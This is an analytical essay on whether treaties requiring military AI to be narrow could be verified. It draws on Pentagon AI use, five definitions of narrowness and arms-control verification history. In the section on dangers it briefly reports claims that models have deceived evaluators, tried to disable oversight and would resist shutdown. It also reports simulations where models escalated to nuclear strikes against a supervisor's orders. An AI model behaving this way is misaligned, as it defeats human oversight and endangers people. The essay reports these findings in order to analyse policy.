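# Should limits that keep military AI narrow give way to limits that are easier to verify?

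## Military AI, general-purpose models and the checking of agreements

Military AI is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, such as finding vehicles in drone video or summarising intelligence. States have long restricted weapons by agreement, and some proposals would extend this practice to AI through a narrowness limit, which would let armed forces use systems built for specified tasks but forbid general-purpose ones. Rivals who signed such an agreement would want to check each other's compliance, but it is hard to tell from outside how general a piece of software is.

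No global agreement currently regulates military AI. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper by a Harvard study group, describes overlapping, non-binding frameworks instead.

### Single-task systems, general-purpose models and agents

Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in April 2017, began as a single-task system. Its engineers trained image-recognition software on drone video, including thousands of hours from Somalia, and the software then marked people and vehicles in new footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates the system's arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. Such a detector takes in an image and returns labels and positions. It cannot draft an order or write a computer program, because it has no way of receiving such a request.

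A narrow system can still do serious harm. Shabibi writes that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven flagged a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two farm workers and tore an arm off a third. The US military rejected the survivor's claim.

A general-purpose model is an AI model trained on broad data that can do many tasks it wasn't specifically built for. The Belfer Center calls these foundation models, gives Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT as examples, and traces them to a 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, a new design of neural network. An analyst can ask one such model to translate an intercepted message, then to write code that sorts a database, then to compare two plans of attack. The software stays the same between requests and its purpose depends on the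 user, which makes it difficult to write a treaty about.

An agent is a general-purpose model connected to tools and run in a loop. The model proposes a step, such as a database query, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task is complete or a person intervenes. Harper reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026) that Pentagon staff had made 100,000 agents on the department's own AI platform by the spring.

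Real products do not fit neatly into these categories. Maven has grown from an image detector into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines many data feeds for commanders. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. Until the autumn of 2026, it also contained Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. An inspector asking whether Maven is narrow would therefore have to specify which part of it they meant and on what date.

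### How developers make a model and how users change it

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output for a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. During training, a computer sets the weights by feeding the model examples, measuring how far its outputs fall short, adjusting the weights slightly and repeating this an enormous number of times. This takes a lot of computing power, or compute, which engineers measure by the chips available or the operations a task uses. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* describes leading models of the GPT-4 period as the product of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks.

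Inference, which means running a finished model, takes far less compute per use than training, so a copied or stolen model is useful to people who could never have made it. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of LLaMA, a language model that leaked onto the message board 4chan even though its developer, Meta, had tried to restrict it. Many uses together can still require a lot of compute. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September 2026 that the department lacks the computing capacity for all the AI it is adopting, and that it should pick models of the right size and scope for each job to reduce the cost of inference. The largest military user therefore already has some reason to prefer smaller, more specialised models, but that reason is budgetary, and the Pentagon could ignore it once it had more chips.

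Two cheaper processes change what a model can do, or move its abilities elsewhere:

- Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It adapts the model to a use without repeating the expensive first stage. The US military is deploying what Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, calls "military-tuned" frontier models, frontier models being the most capable in existence at a given time.
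- Distillation is training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a general-purpose model labels a million radio transcripts as urgent or routine, and engineers then train a small classifier on those labels. The classifier does one thing and runs on modest hardware, but its skill came from a general-purpose model.

Fine-tuning and distillation matter for a narrowness limit because they make it harder to infer from an inspection what a model's owner could have the next month. The owner can fine-tune any weights it keeps. Distillation can produce a tool that passes every test of narrowness even though its owner depends on a general-purpose model to make the next version.

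### What armed forces use general-purpose models for

The United States is the best-documented case, and most of the use there is office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its personnel access to commercial models. It began with Google's Gemini and has since added ChatGPT and Grok. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the platform and that about half a million did so nearly every day. He said roughly 80,000 people used generative AI before the platform opened, on models that the department's own laboratories had developed. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher count from the same days, but on either figure most of the workforce has used a general-purpose model. Mazol also said the department would put frontier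 models on its secret and top-secret networks.

The use of AI in intelligence and targeting is harder to observe. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a report from the BBC's Spanish service, says that analysts used Claude through Maven to work on intelligence data. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports Stanley's statement that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. These reports do not show that Claude chose the targets, because Stanley credited the whole platform, which includes older image recognition and data fusion tools, and sorting intelligence is different from choosing what to hit. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official said US forces had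 used Grok in the strikes, but that statement does not establish what Grok did.

The Pentagon stopped using Claude in October 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift certain restrictions on its use. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which relays the BBC in Korean, reports that the department had meant to finish removing the model by the end of August but missed the date because several of its systems contained it. The department was late even though it had full access to its own networks and every reason to hurry. A foreign inspector would find it much harder to confirm that no general-purpose model remained anywhere in those networks.

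Evidence from other countries is thinner. The Belfer Center reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations, but this is university research and does not show what the People's Liberation Army has fielded. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had cut off an Iran-linked user who had used Claude to track US naval forces, compile targeting material and look for weaknesses in shipboard systems. *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data* (Schuler, 2026) does not identify the user as part of an armed force, but the work it describes is military, and the user did it on a commercial service that anyone can sign up for.

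### How states check on each other

Verification is how parties to an agreement judge whether the others comply. The oldest and cheapest method is the declaration, in which a state reports what it holds or what it has destroyed. The treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions rely largely on declarations. Lamberth and Scharre point out that these treaties require no formal inspections but oblige members to be open about eliminating their stockpiles. A declaration from an untrusted rival is weak evidence on its own, but it gives the other side a specific claim to check.

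Inspection is one way to check compliance with an agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty both provide for site visits. Inspectors do best when they have something to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned Moscow's SS-20 missile but permitted its SS-25. The two looked the same from the outside, but their warheads differed, as did the neutrons they gave off, so technicians built a detector that could tell the missiles apart with little disturbance to the base.

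States also watch each other from a distance, without needing permission, through photographic satellites, electronic eavesdropping and ordinary spying. The American and Soviet governments relied on their own intelligence to check the SALT I, SALT II and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties, which all covered large objects that sat in known places or had to be tested in the open.

AI offers much less to look at, since a model's weights are a file. A satellite can photograph a data centre, and analysts may be able to estimate its power supply, but the image doesn't show which model is running inside or what it is being used for. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat against an objective standard, and that AI has no equivalent. Research into the inner workings of neural networks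 might one day supply one, but they judge that it does not yet produce evidence that experts in general would accept. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe raise a second difficulty in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical and closely intertwined, so checking one would expose many of a rival's military and economic secrets.

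Even declarations are scarce. Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that experts have called on the Pentagon's AI office, now the Super Intelligence Office, to publish the kind of information it supplied under its old name. This is also a poor period for verified agreements on weapons that are easy to count. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

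### Desirable, verifiable, enforced

People debating limits on military AI often treat three separate questions as one: whether a limit is desirable, whether anyone can verify it, and whether anyone would respond to a violation.

The desirability of a limit depends on what the parties would gain and give up if everyone complied. Lamberth and Scharre describe states as weighing a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which includes both suffering and effects that destabilise relations between states. On this account, most governments gave up chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers kept nuclear weapons, which are far worse but far more useful to them. On the first day of the Iran war, which has sharpened the debate over AI, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites press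 reports that attribute the strike to US forces and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI; the Pentagon has not released its own findings. Minab is a strong argument for some kind of restraint but a weaker one for narrowness, since a single-task system working from an old database could have made the same mistake. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer has answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Taken literally, this objection would not apply to a mutual limit if each side could tell that the other was complying.

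Whether a limit can be verified is independent of whether it is worth having, and a limit that is easy to check can still be pointless. Keeping military AI narrow may turn out to be desirable but hard to verify, so showing that it is desirable would not show that compliance can be checked.

Detecting a violation achieves little unless the injured party responds, because a state that expects no response has little reason to fear being caught. Lamberth and Scharre treat the expectation of a response in kind as the main reason states keep their agreements, ahead of a treaty's legal status. They draw on a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. But a prompt response does not always preserve the limit. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held back from bombing each other's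 cities. In August 1940 German aircraft strayed off target and bombed central London by accident. The breach was obvious and Britain quickly bombed Berlin in return, but the restraint collapsed and Hitler launched the Blitz.

Instead of requiring military AI to be narrow, states could limit computing power, the settings in which armed forces use AI, access to the weights of the strongest models, or autonomy in lethal decisions, which was the subject of talks in Geneva in November 2026. The choice depends on how far an agreement can rely on a narrowness rule. The rule could be the anchor of the agreement, meaning that each party complies mainly because it sees the others complying with that rule. The parties would then need to be able to detect a serious breach in time to act on it. It could also be a supporting rule that tells commanders and procurement officers what they may not buy, while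 rivals rely on a more visible limit for reassurance. Or negotiators could leave it out if they think a rule nobody can check will bind only the states that would have behaved well without it.

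## What a limit to narrow systems would allow and forbid

Two detailed arguments for narrower AI would each allow some systems that aren't narrow, but they differ on which ones. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) is about AI as a whole. Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, describes narrow AI as "deliberately trained to do a particular task or small set of tasks". Such a system needs retraining before it can do anything else. He wants governments to prevent the development of systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of top human experts. A system that lacks one of the three could be developed under lighter rules.

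Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI" for the systems his limits would still allow. These include AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but also general-purpose models of roughly human ability, provided that people can reliably control them. Under his rules, an army could therefore keep a general-purpose assistant. Aguirre writes little about weapons in the essay, but he states that any AI in weaponry or command systems must be trustworthy and secure, "which current AI simply is not".

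In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) conclude that it may be necessary to "insulate military AI systems" from commercial foundation models, mainly because nobody can trace what went into such models. Military engineering normally requires a record of every component and step. Developers train commercial models on text and images from across the web, where an adversary can plant poisoned examples. They also rely on many people to label data and score outputs, any of whom could introduce a flaw. The training data also contain personal information, which attackers can extract by querying the finished model and which armed forces can use to find people.

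Khlaaf and her co-authors leave open whether states should build their own foundation models solely for military use, though they doubt this would fix the models' inaccuracy. Their limit therefore distinguishes models by commercial or military origin, and a military model could be as general as its makers liked. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf similarly called commercial models a much greater safety and security threat than "military purpose-built models".

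A narrowness limit is stricter than either proposal, because it would forbid both Aguirre's controllable assistants and the military-only foundation model. The obvious argument for the extra strictness, that "no general-purpose models" is a short rule everyone can understand, depends on everyone understanding it the same way.

### Four dangers

Of the dangers of military AI, loss of control is the one that a limit to narrow systems addresses best. Aguirre argues that nobody knows how to make an advanced system reliably value what its owners want, and that a capable system with almost any goal will have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. He points out that some models have already deceived their evaluators and tried to disable oversight. People can also give up control gradually and by choice. A commander whose enemy uses AI to plan faster will start to do the same and,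 because the advice is usually good, will end up merely approving it. Both problems are much less of a worry with a single-task system such as a chess program, which may play moves that nobody foresaw but does nothing except play chess.

Escalation is a more mixed case. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five off-the-shelf language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played national leaders in simulated crises. Another model worked out the consequences of their actions. All five showed statistically significant escalation early on, some of it sudden, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues later found similar behaviour in twelve newer models, including simulated nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders. These models are well out of date and the crises were simulated, but the results give some reason to keep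 general-purpose models away from decisions about war.

Single-purpose systems can raise the risk of war too. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches and reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. The Belfer Center warns that autonomous weapons can cut the time between detecting a target and firing from minutes to seconds. That would leave someone like Petrov less time to catch an error, whatever kind of model the weapon contains.

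Unreliable targeting is even less closely linked to generality. The main precedent in *Mind the Gap* is a group of Israeli systems, including Lavender and Gospel, that used personal data to help select targets in Gaza. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that none of them was a foundation model. General-purpose models do add errors of their own. In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a Democracy Now! interview, Khlaaf recounts how Israeli forces used a language model to translate intercepted Arabic. The model confused a payment with a payload, and people were put on a target list before someone caught the mistake. But she also faults the older vision systems that feed into the same chain of decisions. A limit to narrow systems would forbid using the language model for translation but would still allow Lavender.

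Critics of military AI have proposed remedies that do not distinguish between narrow and general systems. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that foundation models must meet the same assurance standards as other defence systems, which would require proof that they are reliable. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, signed by more than 130 organisations, calls on states to halt the use of AI tools in targeting, whether the tool is a language model or a purpose-built target generator.

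The last danger is that one side gains a decisive advantage. Aguirre argues that if a state seemed close to building an AI that could disarm everyone else, its rivals would try to steal or destroy the AI, beginning with sabotage and possibly ending in war. A limit on military AI would address only part of this danger, because in Aguirre's scenario a company builds the system, perhaps with a government's help, and a rule for armed forces wouldn't stop the company from finishing it. Rivals would then have to trust the state to keep the rule when breaking it would be most valuable.

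### Three test cases

Case A is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and dives on a target. It carries only one model, a vision model trained only to recognise vehicles. The system's narrowness does not determine whether a person must approve the strike.

Case B is a general-purpose agent, run in a data centre, that drafts target lists and plans for a headquarters, where officers read the drafts and decide. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes armed forces bringing AI into this kind of work, from choosing targets to weighing likely civilian harm. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* cautions that officers can hardly check such recommendations under time pressure, and that the software has narrowed their options before they begin. Khlaaf calls the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial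 in practice, because people tend to accept the machine's recommendations.

Case C is a drone with a small model distilled from a general-purpose one. The drone receives its tasks over a radio link from a general-purpose model elsewhere. That model might send the drone to search a road for fuel trucks, then use its report to choose the next task. If the link fails, the drone can finish the search but cannot plan another.

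### Five definitions of narrow

Under the first definition, a system is narrow if its developers trained it only on data for its task. This is close to Aguirre's wording. Case A passes and Case B fails. Case C probably passes, because the drone's model learned only from pictures of roads and vehicles and from short commands. A general-purpose model supplied the labels, but they would look much the same if a person had written them.

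Negotiators would still have to decide how broad a single task can be. Aguirre disagrees with people who call language models narrow because they train on one task, predicting text, since doing that well takes many different abilities. Driving a car is a harder example because it sounds like one task, but Aguirre notes that driving safely takes wide knowledge of the world.

A second approach is to measure capability and call a system narrow if it fails at everything outside its specified task. Aguirre's definition of strong generality includes the ability to learn new tasks and to do tasks that nobody deliberately trained the system for. He counts GPT-4 as general, but not autonomous vehicles or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. On this test, the munition is narrow and the headquarters agent is general. The drone in Case C is narrow if the testers switch off its radio and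 general if they leave it on.

Test results also go out of date, because developers update general-purpose models every few months. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon's operational test office, which lost about half its staff in 2025, has not adapted its methods to such models. A military faces these problems even when it tests its own software and doesn't have to show the results to a rival.

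Under a definition by permitted function, a system is narrow if its owner may use it only for tasks on an agreed list. Case B can now pass if drafting target lists and drafting plans are both on the list, even though the same software could translate intercepts or write code for a cyberattack. Case C passes in the same way. Aguirre avoids this result in his proposal for legal liability by requiring developers to design and train a narrow system specifically for its fixed set of tasks, but that brings back the training test. Permissions are also easy to change, since a commander can give the agent in Case B a new job without changing its weights.

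Negotiators could instead define narrowness by hardware, so that a system counts as narrow if its chips are too weak to run a general-purpose model. The munition and the drone itself in Case C would pass, and the data centre in Case B would fail. Proposals to cap the chips on board a weapon start from this idea. But a data centre whose software could only search drone footage for vehicles would also fail. A system with small chips may still become able to run a general-purpose model, because developers keep making these models smaller. Systems that use little computation can also be powerful. Aguirre estimates that the computation behind AlphaFold was about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's.

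Under the fifth definition, a system is narrow only if neither its makers nor its operators depend on a general-purpose model. Case C fails because one general-purpose model trained the drone and another directs it. Case B fails outright. Case A passes if people labelled the pictures and wrote the software, but on a strict reading it would fail if even one engineer had used an AI coding assistant.

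Aguirre's method of counting computation could draw this line. It adds a distilled model's computation to that of the larger model it was distilled from, and continues back along the chain until a human made a significant change to the input. Negotiators could argue for a long time over what counts as significant. If they followed Khlaaf and her co-authors and objected only to commercial models, Case B would be allowed as long as the armed forces had built the agent's model themselves from traceable data.

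| A system is narrow if... | Case A: munition | Case B: headquarters agent | Case C: linked drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| developers trained it only on data for its task | Narrow | General | Narrow, if the source of the labels does not count |
| it fails tests outside its task | Narrow | General | Narrow with the radio off, general with it on |
| its owner may use it only for listed tasks | Narrow | Narrow, if the list includes target lists and plans | Narrow, if its tasks are on the list |
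| its hardware is too weak for a general-purpose model | Narrow | General | Narrow on the drone, general at the other end of the link |
| nobody needs a general-purpose model to make or run it | Narrow, if people did the labelling and coding | General | General |

### Why a treaty needs one definition

Suppose two rivals sign a treaty that allows "narrow systems only". One fields the drone in Case C and cites its modest chip as evidence that the drone is narrow. The other replies that a general-purpose model trained the drone and gives it its orders. Both states are reading the treaty honestly, so the second cannot tell whether the first has cheated or the clause is badly written, and it doesn't know whether to retaliate. Fujimoto and Benz argue more generally that international oversight of military AI needs precise definitions of capabilities, and that human oversight remains critical until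 states accept such definitions.

Using several definitions at once would help only if the text included a rule for combining them. Of the three cases, only the munition would be legal if a system had to pass all five tests. If passing one were enough, all three would be legal, including the general-purpose agent that drafts target lists.

The text would also have to say what counts as a system. Aguirre favours building powerful tools out of many limited components, so that the whole is general and capable while people can still follow what passes between the parts. Inspectors could approve such a tool if they tested each component separately, but would reject it if they tested the whole. Case C depends on the same choice, since the drone is a limited component of something much more general.

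The best choice depends on which danger the parties care about most. If it is tampering and untraceable data, the dependence test fits best, although it could exclude a great deal of ordinary software. A capability test on the whole system, with its radio on, is better suited to loss of control. None of the five does much about unreliable targeting. Case A passes every one, yet a vehicle detector can mistake a bus for an army truck, especially when the battlefield looks different from its training pictures. Negotiators could leave targeting off the list of permitted functions, but they would then be limiting what armed forces use AI for, however general the software is.

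A full narrowness limit combines two of the tests: the system may do only specified tasks, and it must lack general capabilities. Applied to whole systems, this limit allows Case A and forbids Cases B and C. This reading best matches Aguirre's fear of losing control, but it would require governments to give up far more than his own proposal would. It would also forbid the chatbots that Pentagon staff use for office work, so a government could not use this limit to ban the agent in Case B without losing those chatbots too.

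## What makes an arms limit checkable

Any limit on military AI would face a problem much older than AI, which is that inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses this problem to explain why rivals rarely agree to limit arms. Rivals who match each other's weapons spend a fortune to end up roughly where they started, so both would gain from a deal to stop. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they rarely make one, since a state could let its rival's inspectors look around. But an officer who visits an air base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

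### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Coe and Vaynman build a model of two states that bargain, period after period, over a disputed stake worth 1 each time. One state could secretly arm. The other monitors it and can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own, all of which are costly. Under a deal, the monitoring state offers better terms and its rival stays unarmed. In slightly simplified notation:

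- δ is the weight both states give to the next period compared with the present one, which makes the stake worth 1/(1 − δ) in total.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and k is what it costs.
- τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- N is what the arming state can expect once it has its new weapons. P is what it can expect if its rival catches and punishes it, and C is what it can expect with no deal and no inspectors.
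- S is what remains of the total after each state has received what it would get under punishment, so it is the most that the deal can add.
- W(τ) is what the monitoring state can expect from a war or an arms race, given what it has learned from monitoring at level τ.

Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement:

δS(λ + τ(1 − λ)) ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

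The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost. The left-hand side is what the cheater stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either when the new weapons appear or earlier through monitoring. The inequality sets a minimum for τ. If spies and satellites alone can reach that minimum, the two states don't need inspections.

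Monitoring must also leave the inspected state safe. This is the security requirement:

1 + δW(τ) + δ(λN + (1 − λ)C) − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The left-hand side is the sum of what the two states could get by breaking the deal. The inspected state could take the current settlement, then expel the inspectors and arm openly. The monitoring state could attack, using what it has learned. If those two options are together worth more than the whole stake, no division of the stake will keep both states in the deal. W rises as monitoring reveals more, so this requirement sets a maximum for τ.

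No level of monitoring can satisfy both sides when the minimum is above the maximum. As an invented example, let δ be 0.9, so that the whole stake is worth 10, with λ at 0.2 and k at 0.1. Without inspections, a conflict would give the monitoring state 6 and its rival 3, but a newly armed rival could expect 7. Intelligence alone exposes cheating 30% of the time. Suppose that every further 10 percentage points of detection shifts 0.05 of the value of a conflict from the inspected state to the monitoring state. Then τ must lie between about 0.66 and 0.92, which leaves ample room for a deal. If every 10 points shifts 0.15 instead, the maximum falls to 0.51. The minimum rises to 0.80, because a state with more to gain from conflict will offer less to preserve the deal.

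The model also implies that if monitoring gave the monitoring state no militarily useful information, the two sides could always make a deal, however quickly one of them could arm. Fast cheating requires better monitoring, but it rules out a deal only when monitoring is itself dangerous. This may be too optimistic for AI. Coe and Vaynman assume that enough inspectors with enough access would eventually see everything, but an inspector could stand in a data centre all day without learning what its software can do. They also assume that monitoring produces no false alarms, and note that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain because an honest state might be punished.

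Their historical evidence is strongest on Iraq. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

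In talks on the American–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. The final treaty relied on narrower access, including a sensor at one missile plant that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

### Four kinds of technology

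Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two features of the technology to explain much of why the trade-off is mild for some weapons and severe for others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how developers make it, where its owners deploy it and how fast they could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors examining a widely used technology will learn about much more than the weapon in question.

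| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to distinguish | Few obstacles: long-range missiles from 1970 | Inspections reveal too much, but states can often do without them: warships |
| Military use is hard to distinguish | States need inspections and can tolerate them: nuclear material | States need inspections and cannot tolerate them: anti-satellite weapons |

Long-range missiles moved from the bottom left of the table to the top left. When the superpowers discussed a freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for space flight. The United States therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles sat in underground silos and space rockets had grown larger, so the SALT talks could succeed without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change. Vaynman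 and Volpe argue that satellites could already see the Soviet launch sites in 1962, and they credit the changes in the rockets instead. The disagreement matters for AI because if better sensors made missile limits checkable, they might do the same for AI limits. If the missiles themselves had to become recognisable, AI developers would have to build systems that outsiders can tell apart.

Military use of nuclear material is harder to check, because a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. A satellite may find the plant but cannot show which it is doing. States nevertheless let international inspectors in under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and Vaynman and Volpe think they could accept inspections because nuclear plants are separate from most other military activity. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial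 secrets about nuclear technology, but they did not claim that the visits would expose the rest of their country's defences.

Warships were the opposite case. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without any inspections. A foreign inspector in a shipyard could have learned a great deal about a country's trade and navy, but none was needed, because battleships had heavy guns and armour and took years to build in places that spies could watch.

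Anti-satellite weapons present both difficulties. A spacecraft that can dock with satellites to repair them can also wreck them. In the talks of 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked the United States to count its Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about American satellites. The worsening relations of those years seem a weaker explanation for the failure of the talks, because the superpowers still signed the SALT II missile treaty in June 1979, while the anti-satellite talks were making no progress.

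Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapon technologies, splitting some by period to get 29 episodes. They judge that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The result is less decisive than it sounds because they coded both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. Only two episodes fall in the category where agreement should be easiest. The theory also predicts "modest prospects" for both mixed categories, so either a success or a failure can count in its favour. It is more persuasive about the hardest category, where there was only one agreement in five episodes, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

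### Does AI belong in the worst category?

Vaynman and Volpe predict that states will refuse the deep access a monitor would need, because military and civilian AI are so alike and so intertwined. They suggest regulating behaviour instead. AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied, so this is a forecast, but their point that military and civilian AI are intertwined has held up well, since most Pentagon staff have now used a general-purpose model.

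A narrowness limit is harder to check than their theory implies. Distinguishability in their sense concerns telling military from civilian use, but an inspector checking a narrowness limit would have to tell narrow from general software within the same armed force. The inspector could know for certain that a server belongs to an army and still not know whether the treaty allows the software running on it.

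"AI" covers a file of weights, a drone and a building full of chips, which may not be equally easy to verify. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability and says the strategic competition is over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. That is a fair objection to counting "AIs", but states could count compute and chip factories under a treaty.

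Large data centres look like the best candidate for a category that is easier to verify. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, verification should be fairly straightforward for large data centres because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. For smaller ones, the treaty's governing body could coordinate oversight as each country moved its chips into declared sites. But knowing where a data centre is does not reveal what it is used for. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe code high-performance computers and semiconductors as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put a data centre in the worst category, along with the software it runs. They offer these codings as quick illustrations for technologies they excluded, without case studies to support them.

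One way negotiators could make limits on data centres easier to verify is to limit civilian and military computing alike, so that nobody has to tell them apart. In a note about the 1920s and 1930s, Coe and Vaynman say that a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to monitor than a ban on military ones, but the economy would have lost its lorries. A cap on all large-scale computing would likewise be easier to monitor than a cap on military computing, but it would harm the economy by restricting civilian use.

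Negotiators could also reduce what inspectors see by accident. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping AI data centres away from other computing and from sensitive military sites, and rates the separation from other computing as highly feasible. Under a limit that applied to every user, a large data centre that served only AI would be more like a warship than an anti-satellite weapon, in that it would be easy to find but opening it to inspectors would still be sensitive.

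Vaynman and Volpe's prediction holds for most of what a limit keeping military AI narrow would cover, but not necessarily for the largest computing sites. A model's weights are just a file, and armed forces can use the same file for office work or for planning strikes. Even without considering the AI on board, they place drones from 2006 onwards in their worst category for arms control.

### How much checking is enough

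Even a good monitoring system will miss some violations. Verification is adequate if it catches the ones that matter soon enough for the other side to respond. Instruments can't determine how much remaining doubt a government should accept, and in 1963 disagreement over this helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a nuclear test ban since 1958. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the usual American figure of 20 inspections a year to the idea of sampling a fifth of the unexplained events on Soviet territory. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, which the White House released in January 1963,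 Kennedy said his negotiator had mentioned eight to ten. TIME's *world test ban chronology* puts the American demand at seven by February. Khrushchev offered two or three.

None of these numbers came from seismology. At a White House meeting that month, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), defence secretary Robert McNamara agreed that there were about 60 suspicious events a year. He thought six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough to rule out a significant test. John McCone, the director of the CIA, replied in a separate paper that the Soviet Union could spread a useful series of tests over several locations and escape detection.

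If five of the 60 events were secret tests and inspectors picked events at random, three visits would have roughly a 23% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have roughly a 47% chance. Neither figure is close to certainty, though real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events. Governments could reasonably disagree about whether a 47% chance was enough to deter cheating.

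Khrushchev saw each visit as a risk, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that his country was in "a relatively weak position". He had some reason for suspicion, since Burr and Montford report that Eisenhower had seen inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. In July 1963, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records, Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three visits he had offered. The treaty that the three governments signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the kind that required inspections. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff were also an obstacle, because they wanted to keep testing however many visits were agreed.

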